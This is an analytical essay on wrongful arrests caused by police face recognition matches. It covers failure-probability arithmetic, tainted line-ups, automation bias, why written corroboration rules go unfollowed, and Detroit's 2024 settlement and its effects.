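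The following figures are illustrative. Suppose police run 10,000 searches, and the culprit is absent from the gallery in 40% of them. Officers pursue a false candidate in 5% of those searches. Another 0.2% of all searches start from a picture of the wrong person. Officers skip corroboration 10% of the time. False matches then cause $10{,}000\times0.4\times0.05\times0.1=20$ wrongful arrests, and input errors cause $10{,}000\times0.002\times0.1=2$.

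| Change | Arrests from false matches | Arrests from input errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Halve the model's error rate | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Halve the rate of skipped checks | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Halve both | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Perfect matcher | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Police never skip the check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Police skip the check half the time | 100 | 10 | 110 |

Halving either $m$ or $s$ halves the arrests from false matches. If halving either rate cost the same, a department considering only those arrests would have no reason to prefer improving the check to improving the model.

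Engineers have a standard way of measuring how much each part of a system matters. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, sets out a measure that the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. Let $Q_0$ be the probability that the system fails, and $q_i$ the probability that component $i$ fails. The component's importance is the partial derivative

$$I_B(i)=\frac{\partial Q_0}{\partial q_i},$$

which is the rate at which the system's failure probability changes when one component's failure probability changes and the others stay fixed. Here a system failure is a search that ends in a wrongful arrest, so $Q_0=W/S=s(am+v)$. For the model and the check,

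$$I_B(\text{model})=\frac{\partial Q_0}{\partial m}=as=0.4\times0.1=0.04,$$

$$I_B(\text{check})=\frac{\partial Q_0}{\partial s}=am+v=0.4\times0.05+0.002=0.022.$$

On these figures, the model's error rate matters more than the rate of skipped checks. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% would prevent 4 arrests per 10,000 searches, while cutting the rate of skipped checks from 10% to 9% would prevent 2.2.

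This is consistent with the table, where halving the skipped checks does slightly more good than halving the model's errors, because the two comparisons use different units. One point is a fifth of the model's error rate but only a tenth of the rate of skipped checks. Rausand also defines improvement potential, the gain from making a component perfect, as Birnbaum's importance multiplied by the component's failure probability. In 10,000 searches, it comes to 20 arrests for the model and 22 for the check. Someone deciding where to spend money would also need to know what each improvement costs.

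The model's importance, $as$, rises with the rate of skipped checks. If police always corroborated, the model's errors would cause no wrongful arrests, and its importance would be zero. If they skipped the check half the time, its importance would be five times as high as in the example. The evidence that police ignore the corroboration rule is therefore evidence that their software's accuracy matters, and it is odd to read it as showing that accuracy doesn't matter.

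The term for input errors contains $s$ but not $m$, so better matching cannot reduce it. If anything, a better matcher increases it a little by recognising people like Vernau more often.

The share of wrongful arrests that a perfect matcher would prevent is

$$\frac{am}{am+v},$$

or about 91% with the figures above. The rate of skipped checks cancels out, so real cases could in principle reveal this share even though nobody knows how often police break the rule. The Washington Post's cases give seven out of eight, or 88%. But eight cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample of wrongful arrests, which they are not, the share due to input errors could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about half.

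Many safety engineers would object to the whole calculation. Kroll and colleagues criticise multiplying component failure probabilities because it often leads organisations to dismiss a risk as negligible. A column in *Communications of the ACM* argues that nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to errors by software or by the people supervising it. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) defines risk by how well a system's controls enforce its safety constraints, without using failure probabilities.

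These are good reasons not to use the formula to predict how many people a department will wrongfully arrest. But in the formula, better matching leaves Vernau in jail whatever the numbers are, because that result depends only on which factors appear in which term.

The results about halving are less certain because they assume that changing one rate does not change the other. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's measure, in this form, does not work for components that depend on each other. The model and the check may well be dependent, because a face similar enough to cause a software error can also mislead a detective or a witness. Detectives may also check less once they trust the software more. Either kind of dependence could make the benefit of a better model larger or smaller than the table suggests.

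### The damage to the argument

The argument for blaming the institution is weakest at its fourth premise, that a better model does not make anyone perform the check. The premise is true, but the argument works only if a better model would also leave the outcome the same, and in most of the known cases it would not. Gatlin needed someone to corroborate the match only because the model had matched him. A model that had not matched him could have prevented the arrest without any change in the detective's behaviour.

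The first premise, that the harm passed through a chain of steps, also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Leveson points out that investigators who trace an accident back through a chain of events have to choose where to stop. They often stop at a human operator, partly because, as the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen suggested, it is difficult to trace causes further back "through" a person. An investigator who stops at the skipped check will blame the detective, but going back another step or two reveals software that returned an innocent man, and perhaps an administrator who had set no threshold. Breaking the chain at any of these points would have prevented the arrest.

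The claim that corroboration would have stopped the harm still holds, and Vernau's case strengthens it. Corroboration is the only step that protects people against both a false match and a correct match to the wrong footage. But it works only if the detective checks something other than the face, because an officer who compared Vernau with the man in the video would have found a perfect likeness.

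## When a second check is independent evidence

Corroboration protects innocent suspects only if it tends to turn out differently for them than for guilty ones. Let $G$ mean that a suspect is guilty, $I$ that he is innocent, $M$ that the model picked him, and $C$ that a later check seemed to confirm the match. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(G\mid M,C)}{P(I\mid M,C)}=\frac{P(G\mid M)}{P(I\mid M)}\times\frac{P(C\mid G,M)}{P(C\mid I,M)}.$$

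The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is the rate at which the check confirms guilty suspects divided by the rate at which it confirms innocent ones, counting only suspects the model has already picked. If the check confirms a suspect, a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of guilt by ten, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged even if the check took a lot of work.

A check is independent of the model's mistake if it is just as likely to confirm an innocent person whom the model picked as any other innocent person, that is, if $P(C\mid I,M)=P(C\mid I)$.

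Independence isn't enough to make a check useful. A coin toss is independent of the face search, but heads comes up equally often for the guilty and the innocent. Asking the suspect whether he did it is not much better, since most guilty people deny it too. Conversely, a check that partly repeats the model's mistake can still provide some evidence. A policy that only tells officers to investigate further after a match requires some second check, but not one that is independent or has a high likelihood ratio.

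### Line-ups built around a face match

In many of the known wrongful arrests, the second check was a photo line-up. An officer shows a witness the suspect's photo alongside photos of "fillers", usually five people known to be innocent. If police suspect an innocent man because of an anonymous tip, for example, he will resemble the culprit only by chance, so the witness has little reason to pick him over the fillers. A face search removes that protection because it selects him from thousands or millions of people for resembling the culprit.

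The fillers don't make the line-up an independent check. Officers usually choose them to look like the suspect, so they tend to look less like the culprit than he does. The witness then picks the suspect for the same reason the software did, which is that he resembles the culprit. In Wessler (2024), *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, Detroit's police chief concedes that going straight from a search to a line-up can taint the line-up in this way.

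The size of the problem depends on how often witnesses pick a lookalike. Suppose, for illustration, that the man the search returned has a 50% chance of being the culprit, and that a witness would pick the real culprit 60% of the time. If she would pick a random innocent suspect 10% of the time, picking this man raises the probability of his guilt to $0.6/(0.6+0.1)$, or 86%. If any innocent man the search returns would be a lookalike, whom she would pick 50% of the time, the probability rises only to $0.6/(0.6+0.5)$, or 55%.

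| Chance of picking the suspect if he is innocent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt after one witness picks him | After two witnesses pick him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 86% | 97% |
| 20% | 3 | 75% | 90% |
| 30% | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 55% | 59% |
| 60% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The last column assumes that the witnesses do not influence each other. Even so, a second witness adds little evidence when the suspect is a close lookalike of the culprit, because the same resemblance misleads both witnesses.

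The 10% figure is realistic. *The single lineup paradigm* (Oriet and Fitzgerald, 2017) cites a meta-analysis of staged crimes in which about half of the witnesses picked someone from a line-up that did not include the culprit. If those choices were spread evenly over six faces, about 8% of witnesses would pick each face. The 50% figure is pessimistic, since a lookalike would have to attract nearly all of those choices, or tempt witnesses who would otherwise have picked nobody. The rate for a typical lookalike is probably between the two.

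This changes the earlier worked example, in which police pursued 200 false candidates in 10,000 searches and arrested 20 of them because they skipped a sound check 10% of the time. Suppose instead that they always do the check, but it is a line-up in which witnesses pick the lookalike half the time. They would then arrest 100 of the 200. A department that always follows its procedure could therefore wrongly arrest five times as many people as one that skips a better procedure 10% of the time.

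When the culprit is missing from the gallery and police use no threshold, better software or a bigger gallery will tend to return a closer lookalike. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite evidence that people and algorithms tend to go wrong on the same pairs of faces, so a witness may also be more likely to pick that lookalike. This can cancel only part of the benefit of a better model, because a witness is unlikely to pick a lookalike more often than they would pick the culprit. If the number of false candidates fell from 200 to 100 while their chance of being picked rose from 50% to 60%, wrongful arrests would still fall from 100 to 60.

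Choosing fillers who look more like the suspect works badly as a remedy. Oriet and Fitzgerald tested it by showing people a video of one of two men and then a line-up that always contained the same one of the two, who was therefore innocent for anyone who had watched the other man. Across three experiments, more similar fillers reduced correct identifications but did little to protect him when he was innocent. When the researchers matched the fillers to the culprit instead, both correct and mistaken identifications fell. Police who have run a face search have a picture of the culprit, so they could choose fillers who resemble that picture. This would probably protect some innocent lookalikes but also cause witnesses to miss some guilty suspects.

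A supervisor could easily miss the problem. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* describes a line-up as fair when nobody could single out the suspect without remembering the culprit. A line-up built around a lookalike can meet that standard and still mislead the very witnesses who remember the culprit well.

Yu and Wessler say that line-ups tainted by a face search led to the wrongful arrests of at least seven people. In its later complaint for Robert Dillon, the ACLU puts the figure at more than half of 15 known cases. Neither count includes line-ups in which a witness correctly rejected the lookalike.

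### Robert Dillon

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. Most public information about the investigation comes from the ACLU's complaint, which gives Dillon's side.

An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The complaint alleges that the face search used these photographs rather than a copy of the video. The restaurant's manager told Scott O'Connell, the investigating officer, that the man was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. She had been busy that night and had not seen or heard everything.

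In December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search. O'Connell recorded the result as a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. An officer could easily misread that similarity score as a 93% probability that Dillon was the man. O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon denied everything, said he had only ever passed the Jacksonville Beach exit on the highway, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose.

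On 10 January 2024, more than two months after the incident, another officer showed the manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. According to the complaint, police never showed the girl any photographs. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports instead that two witnesses picked him. Police cited the identifications to deny that they had arrested Dillon on a face match alone.

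That defence would be good if the line-up had been independent of the match. The manager's belief that the culprit was a regular didn't make her choice more trustworthy, even though people are much better at recognising familiar faces than strangers' faces. If she was right, the culprit was very unlikely to be a man who lived 300 miles away, and if she was wrong, she couldn't rely on familiarity to identify him. A second witness who chose the same lookalike would not have resolved this problem.

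O'Connell did order one independent check, a search of licence plate reader data for Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident and the days on either side. Two days after the line-up, an analyst reported that no reader in the county had recorded either vehicle. Suppose the readers would fail to record half of guilty visitors and would never record an innocent man who had stayed at home. The negative result would then lower the probability of guilt from 55% to about 38%. It would not clear Dillon, who could have travelled another way or missed the cameras.

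The complaint alleges that O'Connell left this result out of his warrant application, along with Dillon's denial, his distance from the town and the manager's description of the culprit as a regular. The application did mention that she had picked the same man as the face search. A judge who treated her pick and the face search match as separate evidence would have counted much of the same evidence twice. In the illustrative example, that judge would multiply the odds of guilt by 6 when the line-up justified only 1.2.

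A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, and prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October.

The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that called search results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to base any action on the department's own identification. The complaint argues that an officer could regard a line-up as that identification. This seems right, and it makes the case different from one in which police made no further check, since O'Connell made two and, according to the complaint, relied on the bad one.

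ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the search system, rejected any blame and said its training requires officers to establish probable cause by independent means. Detroit and Indiana have made that requirement more specific. Yu and Wessler report that neither allows police to seek an arrest based only on a face match and a line-up.

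### How a machine's answer sways the reviewer

Before any line-up, someone has to choose a face from the candidate list. That review is also a second check, but reviewers can weaken it by accepting the machine's suggestion without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect with 376 volunteers, 33 of whom they later excluded. Each volunteer judged whether 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some saw no label, while others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair and believed that a computer or another human had made that judgment. The labels were unrelated to the correct answers.

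| Label on the pair | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

When the label favoured a match, the volunteers needed less resemblance to accept one, but they did not become noticeably worse at telling faces apart. The label's effect was about the same whether they thought it came from a computer or a person, so "automation bias" may be partly a bias towards any earlier opinion.

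On these figures, if a match and a non-match start out equally likely, a "same" from a reviewer who has seen no label raises the probability of a true match to about 79%. A "same" from a reviewer who has seen the label "same person" raises it to about 74%. That loss is much smaller than the fall from 86% to 55% in the line-up example, although the 55% rests on an invented and pessimistic figure. If lookalikes are anywhere near as persuasive as that figure assumes, how the face was selected matters more than the reviewer's deference to the machine.

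*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), found that wrong labels lowered accuracy in all three of its experiments. The bias seems to grow when the faces are harder to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, by Barragan and colleagues, found that an algorithm's answers swayed people more when the faces wore masks. The man in the picture that led police to Christopher Gatlin was also wearing a mask.

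A candidate list gives the reviewer more information than a label does. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people recruited online to compare a suspect's picture with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the top-scoring candidate's likeness to the suspect at 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, and the lowest-scoring candidate's at 3.2. But the scores did not affect whom they accused, and each candidate received about a third of the accusations.

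In the other task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes before. That man received 51% of the accusations, compared with 26% for a man who had been in prison at the time of the crime and 23% for one who had served in the military. The two tasks used faces of different races, so race may explain part of the difference in results. Most participants also failed an attention check, and few if any had professional experience. Still, 74% of participants accused someone in the first task and 57% did in the second, and every accusation was wrong.

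Professionals are affected too. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 study in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint database searches before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

People follow a machine's answers only some of the time. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged pairs of faces, saw a simulated system's answer and then judged again. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, but the system alone was right 92% of the time. They rejected many of its correct answers and adopted some of its wrong ones. When the system was wrong, people switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had first guessed and 7% of the time if they had felt certain. Mueller and colleagues gave people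 the answers of a matcher that made no mistakes on the test and told them it was over 99.9% accurate, but none of them got a perfect score.

A human and a machine can do better together than either does alone. Howard and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both cite research that statistically combined human and machine judgements, each made without seeing the other. Combining them helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. The gain would probably be smaller in a police search, because the reviewer sees only faces the software has already selected for likeness.

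Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores and criminal records from reviewers, shuffling the candidates, and adding people who could not have committed the crime, such as those who died before it, so that some mistakes become visible. These changes are easy and probably worth making. They reduce automation bias, but a reviewer who doesn't know the software's ranking is still looking at a lookalike.

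Witnesses face the same difficulty with less information. Megreya and Burton (2008), in *Matching Faces to Photographs*, found that people were only about 70% accurate when they looked for someone among ten faces immediately after seeing him. Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, compared a freely available face matcher with 237 people who had watched real crime videos. The matcher was better at telling guilty from innocent people in the same line-ups, but the researchers had used human ratings to choose the innocent lookalikes. If they had used the matcher's top-ranked result instead, the innocent lookalike would, by construction, have been someone the matcher had mistaken for the culprit.

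### Evidence from outside the face

Most of the checks that would have helped Dillon and others concern where a person was or what he left behind. The table shows how much time and effort the checks take, and the examples come from the ACLU's complaint and from Yu and Wessler.

| Check | What it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence plate readers | A database query, which took three days in Dillon's case | Misses other cars and other ways of travelling |
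| Purchase records | A request to the business | Useless if the culprit paid cash or used a stolen account |
| Phone location | Usually a warrant and a wait for the phone company | Locates the phone, not its owner |
| Fingerprints or DNA | Laboratory time | The culprit may leave no usable trace |
| Verified alibi | Calls, records or a look at social media | Friends may lie, and many innocent people have no proof |
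| Height, build or tattoos | A few minutes with the pictures | Clothing and camera angle can hide them |

Some of these checks could also have found the culprit. The man in the McDonald's collected food without ordering at the counter, so the complaint infers that he had ordered online or through an app, which would have left account details. It alleges that police never asked for these details and never looked for him in older footage, although the manager had described him as a regular.

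Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, though her social media posts from when the frauds took place were location-tagged in Oklahoma. Detectives could have checked those posts before seeking a warrant.

Whether a fact counts as independent evidence depends on how the suspect came to police attention. If the software searches a gallery of local mug shots, nearly everyone it could return lives nearby and has been arrested before. Gatlin's local address and earlier arrests were therefore poor evidence against him.

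Checking a suspect's location becomes more useful as the gallery grows. The Florida system that the complaint describes held more than 38 million images in 2022, and Clearview AI searches billions. An innocent person matched from such a gallery will usually live far from the crime, as Dillon and Williams did, so checking where he was will often expose the mistake. But a bigger gallery also contains closer lookalikes, which makes a line-up less useful.

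Jason Vernau's case reverses the usual advice about line-ups. The software had identified him correctly, so he did not particularly resemble the person who cashed the bad cheque. A teller who remembered that person would have had no special reason to pick Vernau, unless she remembered serving him the same day.

A second check can also lose its independence if the examiner learns what other evidence shows. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Knowing that the software has already named someone might influence an examiner in the same way. Leaving the match out of the request to the laboratory would take almost no effort.

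## Why written safeguards are not followed, and when they are

A police department can require corroborating evidence and still arrest people without it. A written safeguard operates only if it sometimes changes what people do. A corroboration rule does this when a detective drops a suspect because nothing but the match points to him, or when a supervisor refuses to send a warrant request to a judge. If a department's supervisors have never refused a request, either its detectives are very careful or the department isn't enforcing the rule, and an outsider can't tell which by reading the policy.

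The earlier worked example simply assumed that officers skip the check 10% of the time. Sociologists and safety researchers have proposed several explanations for why people skip such checks, and these imply different remedies.

### Legitimacy, habit and workload

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt formal rules because the outside world expects them. Most earlier theorists had assumed that organisations adopt rules because they help to coordinate work. Public opinion, the law and the courts' definitions of negligence all favour an organisation with the proper policies, so it gains legitimacy and resources whether or not the policies help. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and close inspection would expose the conflict. Organisations therefore separate the rules from the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.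 Managers leave the work to professionals, inspections become a formality, and nobody looks closely at results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates.

If this is right, we would expect police departments to have similar policies but very different practices, and to keep few figures on whether the policies work. Detroit's police told BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, that they had no data on how often face recognition had led to an arrest or conviction.

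The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986 after seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA's engineers had known about the O-ring problem for some time. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they kept making repairs, such as adding a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the disaster, calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Before the last flight, engineers warned about the cold, but they had too little data to persuade the managers. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan attributes the disaster to a mistake rather than misconduct. A 2005 summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, adds that groups within NASA kept knowledge to themselves and that people explained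 away unwelcome test results.

A detective who skips corroboration will often arrest the right person anyway. Nothing goes wrong, so he does it again and his colleagues copy him. The habit could last longer in a police department than at NASA, because a wrongful arrest may end quietly when a prosecutor drops the case, while nobody could overlook the loss of a shuttle. Christopher Gatlin's case took more than two years to be dropped, and in that time a detective may close many other cases the same way.

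Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, puts more weight on workload and cost. He describes workers as moving in a space with three boundaries, beyond which they become overworked, the organisation fails financially, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move people towards the safety boundary, usually in small steps that seem reasonable at the time.

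Rasmussen argues that layers of protection can hide this drift, because skipping one has no visible effect while the others hold. His example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping business had each cut costs, and none of them could see the combined effect. This suggests that corroboration in police work will erode fastest where caseloads are heavy and where officers expect a prosecutor or judge to catch their mistakes. Fargo's police chief defended the arrest of Angela Lipps by saying that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause.

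Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule. This weakens the case against any single officer, since a search of the department's successful cases would presumably find broken rules too.

All three explanations could be true of the same department. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether officers skip more checks when their caseloads rise, or fewer after a publicised mistake. The remedies differ more clearly. Meyer and Rowan's explanation implies that outsiders need to inspect results, while Vaughan's implies that detectives need to hear about the cases that failed. Rasmussen would make the safety boundary visible to the people working near it. He has less faith in safety campaigns, which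 he thinks work only while the pressure continues.

### Can human oversight work?

A rule that nobody follows may be worse than no rule. In a 2021 study, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without making them safe, and let vendors and agencies avoid blame for the harm. A police chief, for instance, can answer critics of face recognition by citing the rule that a match is only a lead. If detectives don't corroborate matches, the rule helps the department keep its software without protecting suspects.

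Green proposes that institutions take over much of the work of overseeing algorithms from individuals. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

One reply is that people can design oversight better and test it before relying on it. Walter (2023) argues for using human monitors only in cases where someone has shown that they prevent harm. Green asks for similar evidence. How often oversight would pass such a test remains in dispute.

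Corroboration has a better chance of working than most kinds of human oversight. Much of the evidence against oversight comes from people who judge an algorithm's answer without gathering new facts. Walter cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations. An officer who compares two faces on a screen is in a similar position. A detective who asks for bank records doesn't need to be good at spotting the software's mistakes, because the records can show that the suspect was somewhere else.

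Overseers need time to follow a written safeguard. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green discusses systems such as Gmail's spam protection and points out that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. So a corroboration rule that works in a trial with ten cases might fail in an office with two hundred.

A police department could test its own rule fairly cheaply by giving detectives a few case files built around matches it knew to be false. It would count how many came back as warrant requests and stop those before they reached a judge. The department would learn how often detectives skip the check, without anyone being arrested on a false match.

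### Detroit before the settlement

Detroit is the best-documented American example of a police department that tightened its rules after wrongful arrests. It bought face recognition software for $1 million in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. According to BridgeDetroit, the city's Board of Police Commissioners approved the first one in 2019. The policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required a supervisor to approve each match, and banned arrests based solely on a match. Officers who broke it could be fired.

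Detroit had no such policy at the time of the face search that led to Robert Williams, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. After a state examiner picked him from the software's candidates, police showed six photographs to an employee of the shop where someone had stolen watches. The employee chose Williams, but had not been there during the theft and had only watched the surveillance video, so the choice relied on the same footage that the police had already used for the search.

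The ACLU's complaint for Williams alleges that the detective, Donald Bussa, made no real attempt to find out where Williams had been. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time. James Craig, then the police chief, called the investigation "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

The ACLU of Michigan's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* dates Williams's arrest to 2020, which would put it after the board approved the 2019 policy. But the department said in a statement to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that only general policies guided its officers when they arrested Williams, and that it wrote a face recognition policy after "the incident".

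In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of robbery and carjacking and held her in a cell for 11 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The 2019 policy, which banned arrests based only on a facial recognition match and threatened dismissal for violations, was already in force.

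But the police may not have broken the rule. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains that in each of the known Detroit cases, police put the person the face search had returned into a photo line-up and showed it to a witness. They could then say they had more than a match. Decoupling, habit and workload explain why people depart from a rule, but here officers could have followed the rule and still arrested an innocent woman, because the line-up counted as further evidence even though it repeated the software's mistake.

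### The settlement

In August 2023, Detroit's new police chief, James White, announced stricter rules that would require police to have other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime (Fortune, 2024). Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024 with a settlement, set out in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). Many of its terms correspond to mistakes made in the known cases, including cases in other cities.

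| Mistake | Rule in the Detroit settlement |
|---|---|
| Police put a match straight into a line-up (Williams, Woodruff) | A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
| Police treated the witness's choice as corroboration (Dillon) | Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant on a match and a line-up alone |
| The witness had seen only a video (Williams) | Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up |
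| An officer steered the witness (Gatlin) | An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the photographs one at a time |
| The prosecutor may not have known where the match came from (Lipps) | Police must give the prosecutor the face search reports in every case with charges |

Before an arrest, two examiners and their supervisor must now sign off on the lead, and two commanding officers must then approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. The report on each lead includes a warning that any result is false if the culprit has no photograph in the database, and it lists the number of other photographs of the matched person in the database. This number is useful because if the police have six photographs of a man and the search returned only one, they have some reason to doubt the match.

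The form that the commanding officers sign has boxes for the further evidence, such as a DNA match or phone records, and one of them is "Witness Statements". The directive forbids counting a line-up by itself as further evidence, but a busy commander could still see that box ticked and approve the request.

Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and the city may not weaken the protections. The 2019 policy already provided for some of the other measures, such as weekly reports to the board and dismissals, but these did not prevent Woodruff's arrest. The more promising changes are the stricter definition of sufficient evidence and the larger number of people who have to see it.

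### The fall in searches

Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024, and 9 in 2025. Both the department and the ACLU credit the department's new policy for the drop, which was 91% from 2023 to 2025. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead.

But White announced his rules ten months before the settlement, and the forms that accompany the settlement are marked as revised in December 2023. BridgeDetroit reports that the settlement's policy changes began in August 2024. The annual totals can't show how much of the fall came before the court was involved, although the department's weekly reports to the board might. Three lawsuits and years of bad publicity may have made detectives wary anyway.

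Money is a weaker explanation. Detroit spent about $2.4 million on face recognition and has not paid for it since 2022, but its police still ran 100 searches the next year. They can also ask the Michigan State Police to run searches for them. The department says it includes those searches in its reports to the board. BridgeDetroit tried to check this with the state police, who wanted $1,000 to produce the records. It was still waiting for an answer to a narrower request when it published its report.

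The drop is too large for these doubts to explain entirely, and the most likely cause is that the new rules made searching more trouble than it was worth. In Rasmussen's terms, a face search used to be the easy option because it could give a detective a suspect in minutes. Once a search meant completing forms, getting signatures and still having to find other evidence, ordinary detective work may have become the easier way to start.

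Running fewer searches protects people because it produces fewer false matches that could lead to arrests. But the figures don't show that detectives corroborate the remaining matches more often. The 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023 led to one publicly known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would lead to about 0.1 wrongful arrests, so there would be roughly a 90% chance of none even if detectives were as careless as before.

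The share of searches that produce a lead has changed too. In 2020, 60% of the 115 requests produced a possible match. If the chance were still 60%, a result as low as one lead in nine searches would occur only about once in 260 times. Perhaps examiners have become stricter about which candidates they pass on, which would mean a safeguard operates before any detective sees a name. Or perhaps detectives now use the software only for the pictures that are hardest to identify.

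The effect on other investigations is unknown. If the 91 searches lost between 2023 and 2025 had produced leads at the 2020 rate, Detroit's detectives would have had about 55 more leads a year in serious cases. Some of those leads might have helped solve a murder, and others might have pointed to an innocent person, as happened with Woodruff. The Michigan State Police argue that a ban would make investigations slower and more expensive because examiners would have to compare images by hand.

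The settlement also required an audit of every arrest and warrant that followed a face search lead between February 2017 and August 2023. Auditors had to record whether police had used a line-up and whether they had independent evidence. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the department had completed the audit, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. This seems inconsistent with the department's claim to have no data on arrests. The audit should show how often police in one city skipped these checks before arrests over more than six years, which would be a far better figure than the assumed 10%.

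### Who can see a breach

Officers are more likely to follow a rule if someone outside the investigation can see when they break it and do something about it.

| Rule | Who can see a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary department policy | Supervisors, if they look beyond the paperwork | Whatever the department decides |
| Federal guidance of 2024 | The agency itself, through its own logs | Nothing, unless the agency has adopted its own penalties |
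| Detroit's settlement | Commanding officers, prosecutors and, through them, defence lawyers | Dismissal of the officer, or a court order against the city |
| A duty to tell defendants about the search | Defence lawyers | A challenge to the evidence in court |

The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), federal guidance from DHS, DOJ and OSTP, sensibly recommends treating a match only as a lead, keeping logs, and setting a minimum similarity threshold that officers override only in emergencies. The threshold would address the problem of software that returns a candidate for every search. But local departments can ignore these recommendations.

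Even Detroit's public reporting covers only part of the problem. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for the first days of January lists zero searches by officers that violated policy. The department does this count itself, and the count leaves out arrests made without corroboration after a search that complied with policy. It would be more useful to report how often commanding officers refused to approve an arrest, and their form already has a box for "denied".

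State law can apply more widely than a city's settlement, and a police chief can't rewrite it. Indiana, like Detroit, bars police from seeking an arrest based only on a face recognition match and a line-up. Disclosure laws give information about the search to the person with the strongest reason to use it. New Jersey, according to BridgeDetroit, requires that defendants be told about a face search. This helps a defendant only after an arrest, and Gatlin's case shows how slowly that help can come, but a detective who expects a defence lawyer to question him about the search has a reason to corroborate the match first.

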